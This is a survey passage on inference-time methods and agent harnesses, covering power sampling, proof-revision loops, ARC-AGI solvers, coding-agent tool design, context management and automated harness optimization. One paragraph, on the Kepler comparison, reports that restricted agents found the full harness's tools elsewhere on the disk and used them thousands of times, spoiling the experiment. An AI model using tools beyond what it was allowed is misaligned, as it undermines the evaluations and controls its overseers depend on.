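| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
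| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics for the two Qwen models, and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. Most of the gain didn't require the new algorithm, though. Lowering the temperature gave Qwen2.5-Math 19 of its 25 extra points on MATH500 without using more tokens. A poor training run, which left Phi worse at programming than before, probably explains much of power sampling's large margins over reinforcement learning on that model.

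*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a later test of the same sampler on three newer base models. Compared with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature, the sampler added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, and reinforcement learning remained about 10 points ahead. On AIME, a harder American competition, the sampler did no better overall than greedy decoding. With the smaller of the two Qwen models tested on AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may produce more of it.

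Zhang and colleagues also looked for what the sampler was missing. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Using the base model's own top choice at such positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed a small number of decisions, but at many of them the base model's own probabilities favored the wrong token, and sharpening those probabilities couldn't correct this.

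One of those decisions was the first word, which was always "Alright" for the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its score to 13.2%, achieving about a third of the full gain. This required no additional training of the base model, although the word came from a model that had been trained.

There are faster versions of the sampler. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) restrict the rewriting to places where the model is uncertain about the next token, since rewriting elsewhere mostly reproduces the same text. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many answers in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy. The method still helps only to the extent that the model's more probable answers are also its better ones.

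### Drafting, criticising and revising

A model can also find and repair the faults in a draft, which keeps the good work that would be lost if the draft were rejected. This suits long proofs, where one bad step can invalidate pages of otherwise correct work. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a pipeline that repeats these steps for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 without changing their weights, and each run used one model for every role.

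1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that value rigour above a correct final answer and tell it to admit if the proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves its draft. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per request and nearly always used them all in step 1, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. In a separate request, the model acts as a strict grader. It checks every step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
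4. Optionally, the model reviews the list and removes false complaints.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The software accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

Repeating the check makes the verifier much stricter. If a flawed proof has a 30% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 0.2% chance of passing five. But a correct proof with a 90% chance of passing each check passes all five only 59% of the time. That matters less in a loop, because a wrongly rejected proof goes back for revision. The checks are not fully independent, however, because the same model makes them, so an error that the writer and the grader both tend to make could pass all five.

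The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with each of the three models. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, had given the same models a simpler procedure known as best-of-n, in which each model wrote 32 solutions and chose its best one for human graders. Gemini's solutions earned 31.6% of the marks, Grok-4's 21.4% and GPT-5's 38.1%. The two procedures did not use equal amounts of compute. Huang and Yang ran the whole loop repeatedly to get a correct solution and do not report how many runs they made. In their early experiments they also gave Gemini hints on two problems, such as to use induction, but it later solved both without hints, using more compute.

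The better evidence comes from a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang released their code. MathArena independently ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop. Among the 434 human contestants, that would have moved the model from 92nd place to 3rd.

None of the three models solved the sixth olympiad problem. Gemini's attempt made a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid, and the rest of the proof depended on it. A loop of criticism and revision can repair a proof only if the model finds a workable main idea.

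### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks suit refinement because software can use the example pairs as a partial verifier, running a proposed rule on them and reporting where it fails. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes refinement loops as the defining theme of the 2025 competition.

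Two independent developers, Eric Pang and Jeremy Berman, built early examples. Pang had a model write Python programs, tested them on the example pairs and kept the useful pieces in a growing library. Berman used a similar method with rules written in plain English. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Pang's score as 26.0% and Berman's as 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) verified a higher score from the company Poetiq, whose loop ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

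| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's solver, using three companies' models | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Poetiq's loop raised an unchanged model's score by 23 points, at about 38 times the cost. Within the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which came within about a point of that score without the loop, at a sixteenth of the loop's price. The loop therefore gave its users a lead of a few weeks over the next generation of models.

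The last row of the table comes from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), whose solver beat the best single model by almost 19 points. The solver generates up to 29 candidate answers with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce some candidates from a text version of the grids, some from a slightly distorted picture of them, and some by writing code. GPT-5.2 then reads the reasoning behind all the candidates together and picks the two most promising answers, the number the test allows.

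Land found that on the hardest tasks the most common answer was often wrong, as in the case above where one mistake has probability 0.45. Having a model judge the full reasoning solved seven more of the 167 test grids in the public set than majority voting did. Checking whether the reasoning was logical didn't work as well, since a rule can fit every example pair and still fail on the new grid. Revising answers repeatedly made results worse, because the candidates became more alike and were less likely to include the right idea. On one task the judge couldn't choose a correct answer because all 29 candidates were wrong.

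These results show that the choice of method should depend on the source of the errors. Revision helped in the olympiad, where drafts often contained a good idea and a faulty step. On the hardest ARC tasks, the main difficulty was finding the right idea, and variety helped more. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggests that part of Land's gain may come from mixing models, although GPT-5.2 supplied 21 of the 29 candidates.

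Loops also raised the scores of the next models. In February 2026, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* reported that a 350-line program, in which the model writes and runs code, raised GPT-5.2's score on the public tasks by 10 points and Opus 4.5's by 20. With the newer Opus 4.6, the program reached 85.3%. According to Chollet and colleagues, this kind of automation is reliable only if the model already knows enough about the subject and the task provides feedback that software can check.

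ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. At its launch, The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1%. By July, several developers had reached 99% or more on the public games with loops in which the model writes a program to predict the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. It is hard to tell how much the models contributed to these scores, because in April ARC Prize itself scored 95.3% on the same games by putting as much human knowledge as possible into a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that detailed human instructions can raise the score without improving performance in any other domain, so the official leaderboard excludes harnesses built for the test.

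## Giving a model tools and a working loop

Step-by-step prompting, voting and revision mostly rework the model's own text. To repair a bug in a large program, a model also has to find the faulty file, change it and run the tests. A harness lets it do this, often over dozens of steps.

### One bug fix, step by step

Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Isn't Memory*, describe a fairly typical loop, which their company's coding agent SuperCoder uses. Given a bug report, the agent works like this:

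1. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, the bug report and the history of the run so far.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for every file that mentions a certain function.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the output to the history.
4. These steps repeat. The model opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again.
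5. If the history grows past a set number of tokens, the harness replaces the older turns with a summary.
6. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call, uses up its allowance of turns, or reaches a time limit (30 minutes in their study).

The model keeps no record of its own between replies, so the harness has to resend the history at every step. That history has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

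*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures. C chooses what the model sees, U carries out the model's action and updates the state of the task, and T decides whether to stop. If s is the state, c the text the model sees and a its reply, each step is

c = C(s), a = the model's reply to c, new s = U(s, a),

and the steps repeat until T ends the run.

### What each part repairs

| Part of the harness | What it does | Failure it repairs |
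|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, run code, edit files | The model guesses at facts or results it could have looked up |
| Interface | Sets the form of the commands and of their output | The model has the right idea but writes a faulty command, or misses the important line in a long output |
| Memory | Stores notes, files or an index outside the prompt | The model loses an early finding and repeats the work |
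| Context management | Shortens, summarises or removes old text | The history fills the window before the job is done |
| Planning | Keeps a list of the steps that remain | The model fixes one part of the problem and forgets the rest |
| Division of work | Gives sub-tasks to separate copies of the model | One long history mixes several problems, or the model judges its own work too kindly |
| Stopping rule | Ends the run | The model repeats itself indefinitely, or gives up too soon |

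The value of some of these parts depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested the parts of one harness on four open-weight models. According to a summary by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it found that a planning step made weaker models more accurate but mainly lowered costs for stronger ones. Stronger models can presumably keep track of a task without a written list, but a list may still save them some wasted steps.

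The right stopping rule depends on the task. *AutoLab* (2026) used tasks that reward long, persistent work on making programs faster. Models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness built mainly for fixing bugs, tended to submit too early. The researchers had to add instructions that discouraged stopping early before they could compare mini-SWE-agent with other harnesses.

Dividing the work can be as simple as having a second copy of the model grade a proof, as in the olympiad pipeline. Larger systems have a lead copy that assigns sub-tasks, and some assign them to different models, as Guo and colleagues describe. Every extra copy needs its own prompt and history, so teams of agents use many more tokens than a single agent.

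### Reasoning between actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined step-by-step reasoning with tool use in a form that many later agents, including SuperCoder, still follow. The model writes a thought, then an action, then reads the result (called an observation) before writing its next thought. It might use a thought to break a question into parts, pick out a fact from the last result or revise a failed search.

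The main experiments used the largest PaLM model with its weights unchanged. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In Fever, the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information. The model had three commands: open a page and see its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, and submit an answer. The prompt contained six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for Fever.

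| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| The same, with a vote among 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Tools, no written thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Best combination of ReAct and voting | 35.1% | 64.6% |

ReAct alone did worse on HotpotQA than reasoning without tools. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts by each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But other reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without tools, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Searches that found nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures.

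The two methods therefore worked best together. One combination took a vote if ReAct had no answer after a set number of steps, and the other used ReAct if no answer won at least half of the votes. But the search tool was weak and the gains were modest. The best systems trained specifically for the tests scored 67.5% and 89.5%.

The gains looked larger on tasks that consist mostly of actions. With only one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct beat earlier systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. But the written thoughts may deserve less credit than Yao and colleagues gave them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the examples resemble the test problems, and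 reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. This criticism applies to the thoughts and examples rather than the loop, since a model can't finish a chore in the game without acting and seeing the results.

Model size mattered here too. With the 8- and 62-billion-weight versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Fine-tuning on 3,000 successful attempts made it the best.

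### Tools designed for a model

Programmers' tools suit people, who can scroll through a long file and notice that an edit went wrong. A command that edits a file in an ordinary shell (the text window where programmers type commands) usually prints nothing when it succeeds, so a model needs another step to check what changed. Printing a whole file may fill the prompt with thousands of irrelevant lines.

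In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) treated language models as a new kind of computer user that needs different software. They designed an "agent-computer interface", a set of commands for finding, viewing and editing code and for running tests. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, with one attempt at each. This was far above the previous best, but the earlier systems had produced a fix without interacting with the code, so much of the improvement may have come from having a loop rather than from the design of the commands.

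The comparison with a plain shell better isolates the effect of the interface. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's summary, agents were more capable with the interface built for them than with the shell. In a later example from Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, and 63.2% with SWE-agent and extra tools, though they caution that this comparison is "not perfectly controlled". The newest models can do a lot with only a shell, and *RIFT* (2026) found no collapse in performance when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no other tools.

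A single well-chosen tool can still help. Bhola and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 an index of the program it was repairing. The model could search the index by meaning as well as by exact words, and look up which functions call a given function. They ran 91 tasks three times with the two index tools and three times without them, in an otherwise identical harness. The share of tasks solved was 41.9% without the tools and 50.4% with them.

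The index probably helped by leading the model to the files that needed changing. The agent reached at least one such file among its first five in 84.5% of runs with the index, up from 44.3% without it. But OpenCode, a separate harness that relies on ordinary text search, solved 45.3% of tasks with the same model, and the difference between it and the indexed version could be due to chance. The 8.5-point gain may therefore overstate what the index would add to a harness that already searches well. Bhola and colleagues were also testing their own company's product.

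### Making room in the context window

On a long task, old search results and test logs take up space needed for the text the model will use next. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, measured how much clearing them away helps. The main tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

In the control condition, the model saw the full history at every step, and the run stopped when the history no longer fitted. This is a realistic baseline, because mini-SWE-agent works the same way, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). The other condition, the treatment, added three things:

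- Once the prompt filled half the window, the harness shortened old tool results and kept only their beginnings and ends. The four newest results stayed whole. The older a result was, the less of it remained, with the limit halving each time its age doubled.
- A detector looked for signs that the work had stalled, such as the same command failing twice in the same way. The harness then told the model to try something else.
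- Simple safeguards corrected badly formed test commands, blocked forbidden ones and kept setup messages from flooding the prompt.

None of this needed an extra call to the model. In one run on Django, a web framework, the detector flagged at turn 32 that the model had repeated a call from seven turns earlier without changing any code in between, and the harness prompted it to change its approach. At turn 60 the harness began shortening results, cutting one from 26,684 characters to 512.

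| Context window, in tokens | Solved with the full history | Solved with the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

The benefit disappeared when the context window had plenty of room. With the smallest window, the control produced 59 fewer solutions than it did with ample room, and the treatment recovered 29 of them, about half. This comparison is approximate because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times. The treatment made up for a shortage of space but did not otherwise make the model better at fixing bugs. It could still help models with large windows, since a long enough task will fill any window.

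Most of the gain probably came from letting the model keep working. At the smallest window, the treatment ran for 6,517 turns in total, compared with 3,280 for the control, and used about twice as many prompt tokens. The experiment tested all three changes together, so it can't show how much the detector or the safeguards contributed.

Lewis ran each task only once in each condition, which would be a serious weakness if the difference were small. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, results varied more between identical runs than between the six averages. Lewis's result is too lopsided to be explained by such variation, since the treatment alone solved 34 tasks and the control alone solved 5. A stricter test that groups tasks by their source project is less conclusive for this set. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set,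 complete solutions rose from 31 to 72 of 316, and that gain also passed the stricter test.

The treatment also worked on three other open-weight models without retuning. At the smallest window, Devstral went from 22 to 53 solutions, Nemotron from 16 to 25, and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54.

### Changing the whole harness

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. The benchmark's developers had built a standard harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms that switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the model's score from 42%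 to 78%.

Both scores used the original grading rules, so none of the 36-point gap came from grading fixes. Carlini had also found grading errors, and fixing them raised the Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. For eight tasks, the developers accepted correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected, some because of tiny rounding differences. They dropped a ninth task because its data were no longer online. The post doesn't include a regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the gap under the corrected rules could be wider or narrower than 36 points.

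| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

With CORE-Agent alone, Opus 4.5 looked worse than the older Opus 4.1. The developers suggest two possible reasons. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, in which case part of the gain depends on earlier training. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The developers did not test either explanation, and harnesses differ in so many ways that swapping one for another can't show which part made the difference. The best harness varies across other tasks and models, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* found none that came first with every model.

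### Research systems built by outsiders

People outside the large AI companies can build a harness around a model they did not train, as the makers of the olympiad pipeline and Poetiq's puzzle-solving loop did. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with a custom pipeline run from a laptop. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that such a harness had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008.

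The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. It holds that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies at all, at least one variable has a noticeable effect on it, however many variables there are. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that for a polynomial of degree d and variance v, flipping some variable changes the value by an average squared amount of at least (v/d)⁷. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer.

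Turturean chose the problem, built the harness and ran it with many instances of an Anthropic model that is not public. Some instances searched for existing ideas, and others proposed new ones, combined and tested them, or supervised the work and the messages between instances. Early in the run, they found two known inequalities in the literature and decided to extend them. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. That proof had an exponent of 22, which the instances lowered to 11 and then to 7 when asked to continue.

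It is unknown how much of this was due to the harness. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) credits PSI's system "in combination with" the model, and *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) describes the two working together. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he does not know what role the harness played compared with the model. Turturean's account of the run and its timeline mentions no attempt with the model alone.

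There are some weak clues. The instances proposed one of the paper's main statements before the others, but couldn't prove it until they had proved two that they proposed later. Someone or something had to keep track of that unfinished goal in the meantime. A harness can do this, but a strong model with a simple loop and a file of notes might have managed it too. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large batch of results OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, and assumes that OpenAI had tried it. If so, another company's model had failed without PSI's harness, but that model may have been weaker on this problem.

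A fair test would give the same model the same number of tokens in a minimal loop, with access to the same literature and to Lean. Outsiders can't run it while the model is private, and such tests are easy to spoil. *Kepler* (2026) tried to compare a model using its full harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games with the same model using only two basic programs. All six agents in the comparison group found the full harness's tools elsewhere on the disk and used them, between 92 and 9,148 times each. The developers withdrew their published claim that the harness's net advantage was "roughly zero", and now describe its contribution to their scores as "currently unmeasured".

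## Letting AI search for better harnesses

Engineers usually improve a harness by hand. They read the record of a failed run, guess what went wrong, change the instructions or the code, and run the tasks again. Harness optimization automates this work. A language model proposes changes, and software keeps the ones that raise the score.

### The problem and the loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the problem formally. Let M be the fixed model, H a harness and x a task from the set X that the agent has to handle. Running M inside H on task x produces a trace τ, the full record of prompts, replies, tool calls and results. A function r gives the trace a score. The aim is to find

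H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)], with x drawn from X and τ from p_M(H, x),

which is the harness with the highest average score over tasks and attempts.

Training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the result. No such calculation exists for the text of a program, so each proposed harness has to be tested by running it. A limited number of runs gives only an estimate of the harness's average score.

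The loop in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual steps. In one test, the model MiniMax M2.5 worked on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands.

1. The agent attempts every task twice with the current harness, and the software saves the traces and results.
2. The software groups failures that have the same cause. MiniMax, for example, sometimes stopped without writing the required output file.
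3. The model reads a summary of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one of them. One edit told the agent to create a first version of the output file early. Another told it, after 50 tool results, that it seemed stuck and should change its approach.
4. The agent attempts the tasks again with each edit. Some of these tasks are ones whose traces the model never sees.
5. The software accepts an edit if it raises the number of successes on the visible or the hidden tasks and lowers neither. It merges the accepted edits, and the loop starts again.

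One task was to count the tokens in a dataset. The original agent explored the data at length but never wrote an answer file. With the new harness, it wrote the file and read it back before stopping. Across all 64 tasks, the success rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

### From prompts to whole programs

Successive methods gave the search more to change and more evidence to work from.

| Method | What the search can change | What the model sees before the next edit |
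|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | Traces and grader's comments from a few tasks |
| ADAS | The agent's program | Agents found earlier |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own program, including its ability to edit programs | The code and logs of one earlier agent |
| Meta-Harness | All the code of the harness | Code, scores and full traces of every earlier attempt |
| Self-Harness | Chosen parts of a small harness | Grouped failures of the same model |

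*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searched for better prompts in systems that call a model several times per task, with a separate prompt for each job. For the Wikipedia questions in HotpotQA, the prompt for the second search began as one sentence naming its inputs and output. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, such as to look for the missing fact instead of rewording the question.

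A search that always edits the best prompt so far can get stuck refining one idea. GEPA keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task (a task reserved for comparing candidates), unless another prompt does at least as well on every task. It then randomly picks one to edit, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always edited the best prompt.

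Prompt search also outperformed reinforcement learning on average across six benchmarks. Qwen3 8B scored 45.2% with the original prompts, 48.9% after reinforcement learning and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts. The search used about 3,900 task runs per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for the training. Reinforcement learning did better on the AIME mathematics competition, with 38% against 32%.

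A better prompt can't add a tool or a new control loop, so *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), by Hu, Lu and Clune, searches over the agent's program. As Lee and colleagues describe it, one model programs new agents by building on its earlier discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and has coding agents modify themselves. It keeps an archive of agents, selects one and has it produce a changed version of itself. An agent that becomes better at programming may also become better at improving itself.

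Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *HGM-Dual* that this advantage depends on the task, since planning a trip takes different skills from editing code. They examined a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on a shopping task. Of its edits, 41.8% repeated a kind of edit already tried elsewhere in the search, and 64.2% left the agent's most common type of error unchanged. When they gave the editor a summary of earlier changes and their effects, and aimed some edits at specific errors, the search matched the final scores of variants of the older method with a quarter to half as many evaluations.

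Meta-Harness keeps everything from earlier attempts in files, and a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, decides which to read and what to change. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. One evaluation could produce 10 million tokens of records, whereas earlier methods worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens per step. Lee and colleagues think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

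Self-Harness allows narrower edits than Meta-Harness but doesn't need a stronger model, because the model that does the tasks also improves the harness. Success rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks.

### Which gains hold up on new tasks

A search that tries many harnesses will find some that do well on its test tasks by luck. The best check is to score the final harness on held-out tasks, which were not used in the search.

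| Search and benchmark | Model | Comparison score | Score after search | Tasks used for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, six benchmarks | Qwen3 8B | 45.2% | 54.9% | Held out |
| GEPA, six benchmarks | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0% | 65.2% | Held out |
| Meta-Harness, text classification | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% | 48.6% | Held out |
| Meta-Harness, olympiad-level maths | Average of five models | 34.1% | 38.8% | Held out |
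| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | Same 89 tasks as the search |
| Self-Harness, AppWorld | GLM-5 | 44.4% | 85.0% | Tasks used to find or accept edits |

For text classification and Terminal-Bench, the baseline is a strong harness that people designed. The classification result is convincing because the new harness also scored higher on nine datasets that the search had never used, with 73.1% against 70.2%. In mathematics, the harness retrieves similar solved problems, and most of the gain came from retrieval itself. A standard retrieval method reached 37.5%, and the optimized harness added only 1.3 points.

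The Terminal-Bench gain is weak evidence that the new harness is better, because it amounts to between one and two tasks out of 89, and the search used those same tasks to choose the harness. Zhang and colleagues also used their second group of tasks, which they call held out, to decide which edits to accept. Luck in that selection could explain their smallest gain, GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on hidden software repairs, which is one extra success in 66 attempts. It could not explain GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on the hidden tasks of AppWorld, which involve working across several apps, because that gain is far too large.

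*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on long tasks. The researchers used development tasks to choose a harness, then scored it once on separate test tasks. The chosen harness beat the starting one by 9.0 points on GAIA2 (a set of tasks for general assistants), 9.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Strong models building for weaker ones

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones in 72 runs. The questions came from four benchmarks and were about what people in a story believe or want. The builder received 195 questions with answers, and the researchers scored its harness on a set of 3,900. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% alone, 76.3% on average with an AI-built harness and 91.2% with the best one. The 3,900 questions may include the original 195, but a 5% overlap couldn't explain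 gains this large. For comparison, the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9% with a harness that people had designed.

The weaker model often did little of the work. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions, and in another run they answered all of them and scored 87.9%. Qian and colleagues argue that harnesses mainly recover ability the weaker model has but uses unreliably. That may be true when a harness fixes the format of an answer, but when a program replaces the model's reasoning, the result reflects the builder's ability rather than the weaker model's.

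Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% without one. The harnesses raised its score by 11.0 points on average, compared with 26.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. But Gemini started closer to 100%, and the harnesses closed a similar share of each model's gap, about 46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Nearly all of Gemini's gain (96%) came from one benchmark, BigToM, whose questions are easy to answer with rules. The harness made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never made GPT-5.4-mini worse in the matching tests. Extra rules and instructions can evidently disrupt a model that was already answering correctly.

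A company may accept a specialised harness if it makes a cheap model good enough for one job. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this on seven tasks, including auditing attendance records and approving budgets. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro adapt the harness for each of three small models, then scored the results on held-out tasks.

| Model | Average score, general harness | Average score, adapted harness | Cost per task |
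|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | Not tested | $1.74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.10 |

With adapted harnesses, scores improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model. On budget approval, Gemma's score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%, and Gemma with its adapted harness cost 8% as much as Gemini. The adapted harness gave Gemma a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice.

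Over all seven tasks, the adapted Gemma agent was 96% cheaper than Gemini but scored 9.5 points lower. The comparison also favours the small models, because Gemini kept its general harness and might have become better or cheaper with an adapted one. Yang and colleagues calculate that the savings repay a $20 search after 13 tasks on average. They ran three searches for each combination and kept the best, so recovering the cost of all three would take about 40 tasks.

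The weakest model gained least in writing website tests, whereas the weaker model gained more on the story questions. This is probably because a model needs both room to improve and enough ability to carry out the steps the harness leaves to it. Rules could answer many of the story questions without the model. A harness for writing website tests can supply a plan, but the model still has to understand the page and write the code. Ministral stayed at 0% on two of the seven tasks.

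### How well frontier models do the work

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested five frontier models as harness optimizers. Each model started from a simple harness and had a fixed number of evaluations. It could read traces from the development tasks but saw only an average score on the validation tasks. When it submitted a final harness, a separate server scored it on hidden test tasks. The benchmark measures the share of the available headroom gained:

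g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

Across 180 runs, Claude Opus 5 came first and GPT-5.6 Terra last. The differences among Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too small to rank them reliably. Newer releases generally did better. In tests of two model families released between November 2025 and July 2026, the latest model always beat the earliest.

The value of g can overstate a result because the starting harnesses were weak. Ursekar and colleagues also ran five existing harnesses unchanged. The last column below converts the best average g on each task back into an ordinary score.

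| Task | Starting harness | Best existing harness | Best optimizer, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 73% | about 78% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46% | 70% | about 76% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 61% | about 45% |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 0% | 51% | about 45% |

On two of the four tasks, a user would have done better to download an existing harness. Starting from a better harness left little to gain. On both GAIA and Terminal-Bench, the average g fell from 0.31 with a starting harness that didn't work to 0.02 with the strongest one. Large gains from harness optimization therefore partly reflect how poor the original harness was.

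### What limits the search

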